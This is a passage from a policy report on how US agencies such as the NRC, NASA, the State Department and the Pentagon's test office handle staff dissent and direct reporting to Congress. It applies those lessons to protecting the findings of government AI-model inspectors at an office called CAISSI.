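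According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, Peck complained that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether shaking from the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that some of its related evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept. He concluded that the plant lacked an adequate legal basis for continued operation. *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*, the Santa Barbara Independent's summary of his account, says he noted no immediate or significant safety issue but warned that running a plant outside its design basis erodes its safety margins.

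Peck began using the NRC's dissent procedures in 2012 with a non-concurrence and filed the DPO in mid-2013. The environmental group Friends of the Earth gives the month as June in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) and as July in a fact sheet. The rules then in force were an earlier version, which the NRC had revised in 2004.

He recommended shutting down both reactors until PG&E obtained a licence amendment. He argued that the NRC had to enforce its requirements even though its staff believed the plant was reasonably safe. The review panel disagreed. According to New Times, a local newspaper, the panel concluded that PG&E needed no amendment because shaking from the Shoreline fault would "not exceed the levels evaluated" in the plant's design and licensing.

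Peck appealed, and the plant kept operating. On 9 September 2014, Mark Satorius, the executive director for operations, rejected the appeal in a memo to Peck. Satorius wrote that Peck had "narrowly defined the licensing basis". The licensing basis is the commitments and analyses on which the plant's licence rests.

The two sides seem to have disagreed less about the strength of the shaking than about which standard to compare it with. Peck compared it with the safe shutdown earthquake, while the panel referred more broadly to the levels evaluated in the plant's design and licensing. Both could be right about the numbers if that wider record included analyses of stronger shaking. What the licence required was partly a legal question, and an agency has a better claim to settle that than to overrule an inspector's measurement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had obtained internal NRC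 emails and memos, still had little doubt that Peck was right.

From filing to the appeal decision, the case took 14 or 15 months. The 2023 goals for both stages add up to about ten.

The NRC published the case file on 10 September, the day after Satorius's decision. That morning, an administrative assistant emailed the document centre asking it to make the file public "urgently" (NRC, 2014). Friends of the Earth had already obtained and posted the DPO while it was pending, and accused the agency of suppressing it for more than a year. The group had a point about the delay, although the 2023 directive would also have kept the file internal until the case closed. Because of the leak, it is hard to know how quickly the NRC would have published a dissent that nobody outside had noticed. In a 2017 case that the Union of Concerned Scientists describes, the panel reported on 5 June, the responsible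 director decided on 28 June and the NRC published the file on 21 July.

In a statement of 15 September, *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations. He was by then an instructor at the NRC, so he had some reason to be polite, but he could also have said nothing. The process did not close the plant, but it did require the agency to state its reasons, which outsiders could then dispute.

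### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Pressure to change the NRC's dissent procedures predates Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which directed the agency to reorganise and license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, had already required the agency to ensure that the effect of a differing professional opinion (DPO) on decisions and schedules matched the importance of the safety issue. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent part of one session on improving DPOs and the sign-off process.

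The new rules took effect on 6 March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with a past average of about 59. The goal for a DPO is 11 to 21 business days instead of 135.

A new screening tool ranks dissents by safety importance, and the more important ones get more staff and time. The NRC also checks first whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Employees who review a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish, whereas before they had to fit it around their normal duties. Nuclear News reports no change to who makes the decision or to the right of appeal.

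Mike King, the executive director for operations, told the magazine that the agency had been slow and that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". Delays also hurt dissenters, because an answer that arrives after a plant has started up is of limited use. If most of the past delay came from reviewers' other work, full-time reviewers could eliminate much of it without making reviews less thorough.

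There is still little evidence for that. King said the NRC had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. He did not mention trying it on a DPO, a type of case that is harder to shorten. The 2023 directive allowed 75 business days for the panel's report alone, so a goal of 21 days for the whole case leaves much less time for interviews, outside experts and discussions with the author.

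Ranking dissents by safety significance before studying them also has a weakness, because the agency may rely on the assumption that the dissenter disputes. Peck reported no immediate danger, so the tool might have given his DPO a low rank and a quick review, even though he was arguing that the plant no longer met the terms on which the NRC had judged it safe.

The wider reorganisation could affect the procedures indirectly. In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would combine licensing and inspection in three divisions, for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the agency hoped to finish by the end of September. The NRC said it wanted a single point of accountability for each project. Inspectors could therefore more often answer to the same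 senior manager as the licensing staff whose work they question, which would make it harder to find a panel chair from outside.

Executive Order 14300 also sets deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, and the NRC can lose fees if it misses them. A non-concurrence that took the old average of 59 business days could use up almost a quarter of a 12-month review. Managers would have a financial reason to resolve the objection quickly, whatever its merits.

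The agency also has fewer people who could serve on DPO panels. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators at a 2026 budget hearing that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. A panel needs people who understand the subject and had no part in the disputed position. In a narrow field such as earthquake engineering, few such people may remain, and the executive director might have to approve panels that include someone who helped form the position under review.

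## Do dissent channels change decisions, and what happens to those who use them?

The NRC and its inspector general have repeatedly reviewed the agency's dissent procedures since 1987. Their reports show that dissents occasionally changed decisions, and that many people who filed one believed it hurt their careers. It is much less certain how often either happened, because few people file dissents and the NRC kept poor records.

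### How many people file

NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), the report of a panel of five managers and a union representative, counted 47 formal dissents that the agency had handled since a 1994 review, or about six a year. Thirty-nine were "differing professional views", an informal first stage that the panel wanted to abolish, and eight were full differing professional opinions (DPOs). The number later fell to two to three a year. NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, of which 24 had received a decision and one had been withdrawn.

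Non-concurrence became an agency-wide procedure at the NRC in late 2006. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found 20 non-concurrence forms in the agency's document system from the three years to March 2010. The auditors warned that there could be more, since the office in charge did not track them. A later NRC staff poster, *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, charted non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year.

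Formal dissent is rare at the NRC, which makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review for the NRC's Office of Enforcement, cautions against reading much into the low number of filings. Staff may file little because they settle most disagreements in conversation, or because they are afraid.

### How often a dissent changed the outcome

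The best count of changed decisions comes from the 2002 panel, whose members read all 47 case files, though they were looking for people who deserved an award, not counting changed decisions. They began with 16 candidates and dropped three whose issues were not significant enough. Six of the remaining 13 had already received adequate recognition. The panel recommended letters of commendation for five of the other seven. It recommended cash-type "special act" awards for the last two because their filings had led to changed and improved regulatory decisions.

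At least two of the 47 dissents changed a decision, and managers considered 13, just over a quarter, to have made a significant contribution. More than two may have changed decisions, since the panel did not describe what the six people with earlier recognition had achieved.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) describes one reversal in more detail. The first panel, whose members reported to a director who disagreed with the dissenter, rejected the dissent. On appeal, a second panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision. One case can't prove that the reporting line made the difference, but more comparisons like this would help show whether it does.

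A dissent can also lead to recommendations that are accepted but not carried out. In another case in the same audit, the panel rejected the technical claim but found flaws in the NRC program concerned. The office director accepted the panel's recommendations, but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them.

The auditors interviewed 27 people who had filed. Nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue. Of the 21 who had an opinion on whether the program worked, 11 said it did not. Eighteen would still use it again, some because they were convinced the issue was important.

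In its reply to the audit, management objected to judging the program by whether filers were satisfied. It wrote that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and should be judged by accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The objection is fair, because a dissenter who loses on the merits may be wrong. But the program was failing management's own tests too. The agency had no accurate list of its DPOs, many files were incomplete, and one filer whose panel reported in 1991 got no decision until 1994.

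The later record doesn't show how often dissent changed decisions either. Harrison found that the tracking systems could confirm complaints about slowness but held no data on the other concerns people had raised. He recommended that the NRC "track which NCPs and DPOs made a positive difference" (NCP stands for non-concurrence process). The 24 decisions that the NRC counted in 2014 don't yield a success rate, because nobody published how many favored the dissenter.

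### What happened to the people who filed

Sixteen of the 27 filers in the 2000 audit said some form of retaliation follows a dissent. Among a wider group of 59 interviewees, including panel members and managers, 18 described 30 incidents that they saw as retaliation or as damaging to their careers.

At least 11 of the 30 incidents were failings in how the agency handled the dissent, such as a panel that left out an issue, a late decision or a panel that never met, rather than punishments. Others concerned the treatment of the staff themselves. Four people said that filing had affected their appraisal or career, three said it had led to an investigation or an accusation of wrongdoing against the staff who raised the issue, and two said managers had moved them out of their field. The auditors recorded these perceptions but did not rule on whether any of them was correct.

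Some people who had filed non-concurrences said that managers had lowered their performance ratings in return, so in 2010 the auditors compared the available appraisals from before and after each filing. Three filers had received a lower score in the next period. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower scores to the dissent, but a manager who was retaliating would be unlikely to write that down. The audit also gives no figure for how many ratings fell among colleagues who had not filed, so it is impossible to tell whether three is a lot.

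Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that, in a 2013 survey of people who had used non-concurrence, 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and 25 percent thought they had lost a promotion. Six, five and two people out of eight would give the same percentages. If only about eight people answered those questions, the survey shows that several dissenters felt punished, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

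The NRC's study of reprisal, released in redacted form as NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), acknowledges this weakness. The Office of Enforcement surveyed dissenters twice, first for cases closed by the end of 2013 and then for cases closed from 2014 to 2016. Many respondents believed they had suffered some negative consequence. The study warns against both generalising from such small groups and dismissing their responses.

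The agency blacked out the percentages to protect respondents' anonymity, but the Union of Concerned Scientists received an unredacted copy of the page on DPO filers. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum 2018) infers from the fractions that nine people answered in 2013. In the second survey, every figure was 0 or 100 percent, including 100 percent who reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledges that this could be a single person.

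Few dissenters complained formally. When the Office of Enforcement asked other parts of the agency for records, it found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years. It could not tell how many had been investigated or upheld. No office collected such complaints centrally, and the agency could have counted one complaint several times as it passed between offices. The study suggests that people might keep quiet because they expected disbelief or further retaliation, and because a complaint could end up with the managers it was about.

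The NRC then planned for its executive director to decide by the end of June 2019 how staff could raise allegations of retaliation. The current directives on non-concurrence and DPOs both list the reprisal study as one of the reasons they were revised.

### What the rest of the staff expect

Surveys of the whole workforce are sturdier, with thousands of respondents. The NRC's reprisal study gives these results:

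| Statement | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% agreed (1998) | 77% |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two lines show a real improvement, but nearly all of it came before 2009. In 2015, one in five employees said they had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view about the agency's work.

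About 62 percent of surveyed employees were willing to use the formal procedures, and 15 percent were not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, so roughly one employee in eight would stay out of the program because of fear. The real share could be larger, because the survey did not ask undecided employees why they hesitated. About a third of staff thought that filing would harm a career, and about half didn't know.

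Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, reports that 91 percent of staff knew about the dissent procedures in 2012, so ignorance does not explain the reluctance to use them. He also compares the NRC with Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant that the agency kept shut until 2004, partly because of its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69 percent of NRC staff were willing to use the dissent programs. The comparison is rough, since filing a formal dissent takes more nerve than raising a concern, but it makes it hard for the NRC to treat its own figures as reassuring.

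Few people seem to have left because they feared reprisal. Among departing employees who answered an exit survey between 2014 and early 2017, 7 percent named that fear as a factor.

### Who stayed silent, and who was right

The reviewers heard from people who filed dissents and could learn only by chance about people who didn't. In 2000, for example, the auditors met an employee who felt strongly about an issue but never submitted a dissent, because his supervisor had refused him time to write it up. Another employee, who had served for many years and did not fear for himself, had advised a newer colleague not to file. Several filers said that people close to retirement were more willing to take the risk. If so, the program is least likely to receive dissents from staff with decades of work ahead of them, who may also have the most recent training.

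The studies also do not establish how often dissenters were right. The 2002 panel interviewed filers and reviewers about the process and expressly avoided reopening their cases. An engineer could be right about a weakness in a reactor and never see it confirmed, because the earthquake or pipe break that would expose it may not happen during the plant's lifetime. Michael Peck's dispute over Diablo Canyon is an example.

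The counts may also understate the program's influence. When a manager accepts an objection informally, nobody files anything. Disputes reach a panel only after the manager has rejected the objection at least once, so one would expect a low reversal rate even in a well-run agency. A manager who knows that a non-concurrence form will accompany the document also has some reason to fix the text first. None of the NRC reviews measured this effect, and it could be large or negligible.

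### Four other agencies

The 2002 panel asked a consultant to survey about 20 federal agencies and found their dissent arrangements less formal than the NRC's. The Energy Department had modelled its process on the NRC's. Comparing four agencies with different designs helps show which features matter.

At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), scientists assess the hazards of new chemicals before companies can sell them, normally within a legal limit of 90 days. EPA policy allowed them to express differing scientific opinions and forbade retaliation for doing so. In 2021, several of them complained publicly that managers had pressed them to remove or play down hazards in their assessments. The EPA's inspector general investigated five complaints of reprisal and upheld three in September 2024. The reprisals for expressing differing opinions included lower performance ratings and a transfer.

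This is stronger evidence than any of the nuclear surveys, because investigators examined what managers had done and why. The investigation took more than three years. Its findings cover the managers' conduct, not whether the scientists assessed each chemical correctly. But the case resembles AI testing more closely than work at a reactor does, because both involve a small team, a short deadline, a company waiting to sell a product, and a manager who can edit the assessment.

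At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), managers could overrule specialists who objected. In its final report on Boeing's 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee described two such disputes. FAA engineers thought fragments from a bursting engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but managers accepted the design. On the 787, engineers refused to approve a change to the wing's lightning protection, but managers overruled them after Boeing appealed.

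MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down, caused the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Neither dispute was a cause. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful Boeing had made MCAS. A better dissent channel might have changed the decision on the cables, but it could not have helped with MCAS, because an engineer can't dissent from something the company has not disclosed. The FAA's air traffic organisation has a non-concurrence procedure, but according to Harrison it covers only management directives, and staff may use it only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process.

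Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, engineers had asked for pictures of its damaged wing, but managers had not obtained them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA eventually separated "programmatic" authority, which runs a mission, from "technical" authority, which judges whether it is safe. An engineer who disagrees with a mission manager can raise the matter through a second chain of command that the mission's budget does not fund.

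The arrangement had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might again come off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objection but did not appeal, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed. Unlike before the Columbia accident, the person making the decision heard the objection from senior officials and had to reject it openly. This is close to ideal for a government that wants elected leaders to make policy decisions but also to hear the inspectors.

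A second engineering hierarchy is also expensive. An agency with a few dozen testers could hardly maintain one, but it could give its technical lead a budget and a supervisor outside the unit whose findings are in dispute.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, does the least to change decisions and was designed only to deliver messages. Staff can send a message on foreign policy to the secretary of state's office, and the department's policy planning staff writes the reply, but no panel investigates. The 2002 NRC panel admired the channel's explicit protection against reprisal and wanted the NRC's directive to be as clear.

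In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to urge military strikes on the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a dissent against the new administration's travel ban, and the White House press secretary replied that they could get with the program or go. In July 2021, some two dozen staff at the Kabul embassy warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and Kabul fell a month later. This is a rare case in which events quickly proved the dissenters right, and the warning had reached senior officials in time for them to read it. When a House committee later demanded the cable, the department resisted for months, arguing that staff would stop using the channel if Congress could read their messages. It eventually let members see a redacted version. The department's argument has some force. The 2002 NRC panel had the same concern and advised against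 publishing files unless the dissenter asked.

### Dissent in public, 2025

In the summer of 2025, hundreds of federal employees signed open letters instead of using the internal procedures. In early July, the EPA accused about 140 employees of undermining the administration's agenda and placed them on leave, days after they signed a "declaration of dissent" opposing the agency's leadership. It later dismissed some of them. In August, the Federal Emergency Management Agency suspended around 30 employees the day after they signed a letter warning that cuts had weakened disaster response.

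These employees had not filed a DPO or anything like it, and their letters attacked general policy as well as particular technical decisions. An agency has a better case for disciplining a public campaign than for punishing someone who files a form that its own rules invite. But an employee deciding whether to put an objection in writing is unlikely to separate the two so clearly. The NRC's reprisal study argues that even a mistaken belief in reprisal can silence people once it becomes "office lore", and mass suspensions can become office lore without any exaggeration.

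### What can CAISSI's inspectors use?

CAISI has no known equivalent of non-concurrence or the DPO. Its staff can talk to their superiors, and they are covered by the scientific integrity policies of the Commerce Department and NIST. Such policies forbid officials to suppress or distort scientific findings for political reasons, and give staff a way to report alleged violations.

Filing a scientific integrity complaint means accusing somebody of misconduct. Someone who files a DPO argues only that the agency has reached the wrong technical answer, and the agency must explain why it disagrees. An inspector whose editor has replaced a 24 percent success rate with "limited capability" might have grounds for an integrity complaint, but one who honestly disagrees with a colleague about whether 50 runs are enough would not. Few people will accuse their director of misconduct over sample size. It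 is also unclear whether a scientific integrity policy covers a decision to withhold an accurate report on security grounds.

Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed in May 2025, weakened this route. It returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office, until they wrote new ones. Agencies lost changes made under Biden, when the White House had encouraged them to add procedures for differing scientific opinions. The order also makes a senior appointee, chosen by the agency head, responsible for handling alleged violations. For CAISSI the agency head is the commerce secretary, so an inspector who believes that political officials have diluted a finding would be complaining to someone chosen by a political official.

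The order's stated aim is to restore trust in government science, and much of it is unobjectionable, including its requirements that agencies be transparent, communicate uncertainty and allow for dissenting viewpoints. An inspector could cite these requirements to keep both the 24 percent and its wide margin of error in a report, but a superior could also cite them to hold the report back until somebody has run the test another 200 times. Under the order, the appointee decides which reading prevails.

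### Delay, and the charge that nothing changes

Managers mainly complain that dissent programs use too many resources. In October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wrote that an agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources", and should scale its response to the importance of the safety issue. Some NRC staff had told the 2002 panel that they put off more important safety work to review a dissent. Harrison sorted more than 400 complaints about the procedures and found that people who filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process was effective, while people who decided them worried mostly about whether it was efficient.

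The complaint deserves an answer, but for most of the program's history nobody had the figures to support it. Harrison recommended that the NRC start recording the hours spent on each case. The 2010 budget for running the program was $3,000 and the equivalent of one and a half staff, excluding the time of reviewers and panel members. Long delays had other causes as well. The 2002 panel blamed offices that were slow to hand over cases, reviewers who gave them low priority, and issues that multiplied as cases proceeded.

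Deadlines alone have not worked. In the 1990s, the NRC's goal for a differing professional view was 49 calendar days, and only one of the seven offices that auditors examined met it. Full DPOs took about 200 days on average, or more than 900 if two very long cases are included. Managers told the 2002 panel that 49 days was too short for complex issues, and the panel proposed 60 days for routine cases and up to 120 for hard ones. In March 2026, the NRC adopted a goal of at most 21 business days for a DPO, which is about a month. Full-time reviewers may make this achievable, but it is shorter than the goal that most of the examined offices missed in the 1990s.

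The trade-off is harsher for AI. Even the new NRC timetable could use up the whole 30 days that the voluntary framework allows for government access to a model. A workable channel for AI inspectors would have to produce an answer within days, or else send the finding on with the objection attached and leave the argument for afterwards. The second option causes almost no delay and removes the manager's incentive to wait the dissenter out.

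Other critics say that dissent programs let staff vent without changing what the agency does. The State Department's record offers considerable support for this view, and two changed decisions in 47 is a low rate. Senior NRC managers partly conceded the point in 2018. Harrison found wide agreement among the people he interviewed that the agency would keep the programs even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing and a response.

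That defence would be weak on its own. If hearings never changed anything, staff would soon stop asking for them, and Harrison himself counts it as a failure when a sound objection is followed by the wrong decision. A stronger defence is that the record has uses beyond the original decision, as Peck's case showed. An auditor checking whether someone weakened a finding can start from a dated form that states the original number. CAISSI's inspectors have no known procedure that would produce such a record.

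## Can an inspecting office report directly to the legislature?

An objection filed through a dissent channel usually stays inside the agency whose managers it criticises. Direct reporting can get a finding to the legislature, because it gives an office the legal duty or right to send its report there without prior review by the agency head or the White House. Congress has written versions of this into several laws, but none covers CAISSI, so Congress sees what Commerce Department officials choose to send.

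Justice Department lawyers have argued since 1977 that laws letting an inspecting office report directly to Congress are unconstitutional, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the president's control over officials who report to him. Even so, some of these laws have operated for decades.

### Three offices with a line to Congress

The National Taxpayer Advocate heads an office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that helps people who have problems with the agency. The Advocate sends two reports a year to the tax committees of the House and Senate. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) quotes the law, under which the reports go to Congress "without any prior review or comment" from the IRS commissioner, the Treasury secretary, their staff, or the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This ban is unusually strict because it prevents superiors from even commenting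 on a draft.

Those superiors control much of the rest of the Advocate's job. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *26 USC 7803*), the Treasury secretary appoints the Advocate after consulting the commissioner, and the Advocate then works under the commissioner. The office's lawyers answer to the IRS's chief counsel, although *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Advances Long Overdue Reforms* (National Taxpayers Union, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Advocate hire independent ones. A similar law for CAISSI would stop the commerce secretary from editing a report but leave him in charge of the official who wrote it.

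The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including whether regulators' mistakes contributed to them. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. When the board sends the president or OMB a budget request or comments on a bill, it must give Congress a copy "at the same time", and no other agency may insist on reviewing the document first. If OMB cuts the budget request in half, legislators can see what the board originally wanted. This matters less for accident findings, because the board publishes them itself. The same rule for budget requests would be useful to a unit as small as CAISSI, whose superiors could cut its funding without interfering with its reports.

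The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, so nobody in the executive branch can edit or withhold what it writes. Agencies may comment on a draft, but GAO decides whether to change it. Because GAO has a legal right to agency records, its auditors could compare a CAISSI inspector's draft with the version the commerce secretary received. But they have no general right to examine a private developer's models, and they can't make an agency act. When GAO made 13 recommendations in one report on weapons testing, the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

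The table compares these offices with the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose work is the closest to testing AI models.

| Feature | Taxpayer Advocate | NTSB | Pentagon test director | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head or members? | Treasury secretary | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission suggests names |
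| Who can remove them? | Treasury secretary | President; the law requires a cause, but that limit is now in doubt | President, who must give Congress reasons | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for listed causes |
| Who controls the budget request? | IRS and Treasury | OMB can change it, but Congress sees the original | Defense secretary, who must ask for enough | GAO; the president must pass it on unchanged |
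| Who may edit? | Nobody in the IRS, Treasury or OMB | Nobody outside the board | Nobody, once the secretary has the report | Nobody outside GAO |
| Who receives the work? | Two tax committees | Congress and the public | Pentagon leaders and four committees | Congress and usually the public |
| Must a decision wait for it? | No | No | Yes, full production of a major weapon | No |

### How the Pentagon's test director works

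Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The director judges products that private companies build for the Defense Department, which has often spent years and billions of dollars on them and wants them to succeed. Operational testing means testing in the field, under realistic combat conditions, whether ordinary troops can use a weapon effectively. Computer models and simulations alone do not count.

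The armed services run the trials, but under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, they cannot start testing a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the services must buy for the trials, and the weapon's budget pays for them. The manufacturer's employees may take part only if they would also operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it.

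During the trials, the director can send observers and see any Pentagon test record under a separate provision, set out in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Afterwards, the director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The report goes to the defense secretary, two under secretaries, and the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The committees must receive it "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary did, though the secretary may attach comments. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to move from low-rate to full production until the committees have the report.

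Under a similar law for AI, the inspectors' finding of a 24 percent success rate in the earlier hypothetical case would have reached the commerce secretary and Congress in the same words. If the secretary thought the simulated network was unrealistic, he could have said so in an attached comment, and legislators could have weighed both views. But the law would not have stopped a director from softening the draft under pressure before sending it, because the ban on changes applies only to the report as the secretary first receives it.

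The Pentagon has to wait for the director's report before putting a weapon into full production, but it can go ahead even if the director thinks the weapon is unsuitable. This leaves the policy decision with the elected government.

The wait can also come too late to matter much. When the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 under what the law calls low-rate production. The Pentagon can also send a weapon into use before the full-production decision, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards.

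AI developers also release models in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public. A duty to wait for a report before public release would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. The Pentagon can delay a purchase because it is the customer, but developers decide when to release their models, so Congress could impose a comparable delay on release only by regulating them. Without such a law, Congress could still require the government to wait before buying a model or using it on sensitive work.

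### What happened when the Pentagon cut the testers' staff

The test director's legal protections did not prevent deep cuts to the office's staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. At the time, the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hegseth also named a new acting head and gave the office seven days to end its contractor support, unless its leaders asked for a review.

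Hegseth justified the reorganization by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Some duplication is plausible, because each armed service has its own testers. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Salaries for about 50 people could make up only a small part of that, so most of the saving presumably had to come from outside support.

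A Senate committee asked GAO to review the result. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That article reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, which is more than the office's entire civilian staff by the 2025 count. Vacant posts may explain part of the difference.

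The reductions came as the Pentagon was putting more weapons through a fast-track process that skips some of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the test office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to watch more of these programs. The director can bring any Pentagon acquisition program under the reporting rule by designating it as a major one, but each designation creates more work for an office that has fewer people to do it.

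None of this required anyone to alter a report. Congress can receive every report unedited and still learn less if testers examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely. The law already entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff", but it set no number and included no means of enforcement. In December 2025 Congress required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office, and it authorised the director to bring in staff from federally funded research centres. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department still had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

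A unit of a few dozen people, such as CAISI, would be even easier to weaken this way. A law protecting its reports would also need to protect its staff and budget, preferably with figures that Congress could check. The law could also require the president to tell both houses why he has removed the unit's director, as he must for the test director. No such rule applied when the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns.

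### The constitutional objection

The fullest early statement of the executive branch's case against direct reporting is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Statute Requiring Executive Agency to Report Directly to Congress* (1982). The office, part of the Justice Department, advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows, and agencies normally follow its opinions. The statute required the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to send certain budget requests and comments on legislation to Congress at the same time as he sent them to his superiors.

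The lawyers began with the constitutional rule that executive power belongs to the president. They argued that he can use that power only through subordinates, so he must be able to supervise them, which includes reviewing their reports to Congress. He also needs confidential advice while making decisions. He had a further claim in the case of this law, because the Constitution gives him the job of recommending legislation. The lawyers thought Congress could intrude on the president's supervision only for a "very compelling and specific need". In their view, Congress had shown no such need and could ask for particular information when it needed it.

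The lawyers saved the law by interpreting it to cover only "final" documents, and they decided that a document became final when the administrator's superiors approved it. Congress would therefore get copies only after clearance, although it had asked for them before.

In 2007 Congress told the chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to it "without any prior comment or amendment" by the department or OMB, wording very close to the Taxpayer Advocate's. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008) concluded that officials could nevertheless read and comment on drafts. It also concluded that if the president's reviewers wanted changes, the department could disregard the ban and let the privacy officer make them. In March 2008 the secretary told Congress that the department had adopted this policy.

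The 2008 opinion also abandoned the 1982 balancing test. Under that opinion, Congress can't bar the president's reviewers from changing a report, no matter how much Congress needs an unedited one. The opinion relies separately on the president's authority to control classified and privileged information, which matters for AI testing.

Justice Department lawyers under presidents of both parties have objected to direct reporting. They opposed it for inspectors general in 1977 and 1988, and Congress removed the provisions both times. In 1988 they also objected to a law that required the director of the Centers for Disease Control to distribute an AIDS information pamphlet without anyone else clearing its contents. The objection has therefore extended beyond budgets and policy proposals to public health information.

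The legal argument has a sensible reason behind it. Voters hold the president responsible for what agencies do, and an official who reports to both the president and Congress may not answer properly to either. Executive branch review can also catch mistakes. If CAISSI sent Congress a report on a model's hacking ability before the National Security Agency had read it, the report might miss something the agency knew or reveal a method attackers could use.

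### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. The Supreme Court upheld the firing six to three on 29 June 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners from removal without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

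Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that "[s]ubordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent. In a separate case that day, the Court kept the protection from removal for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

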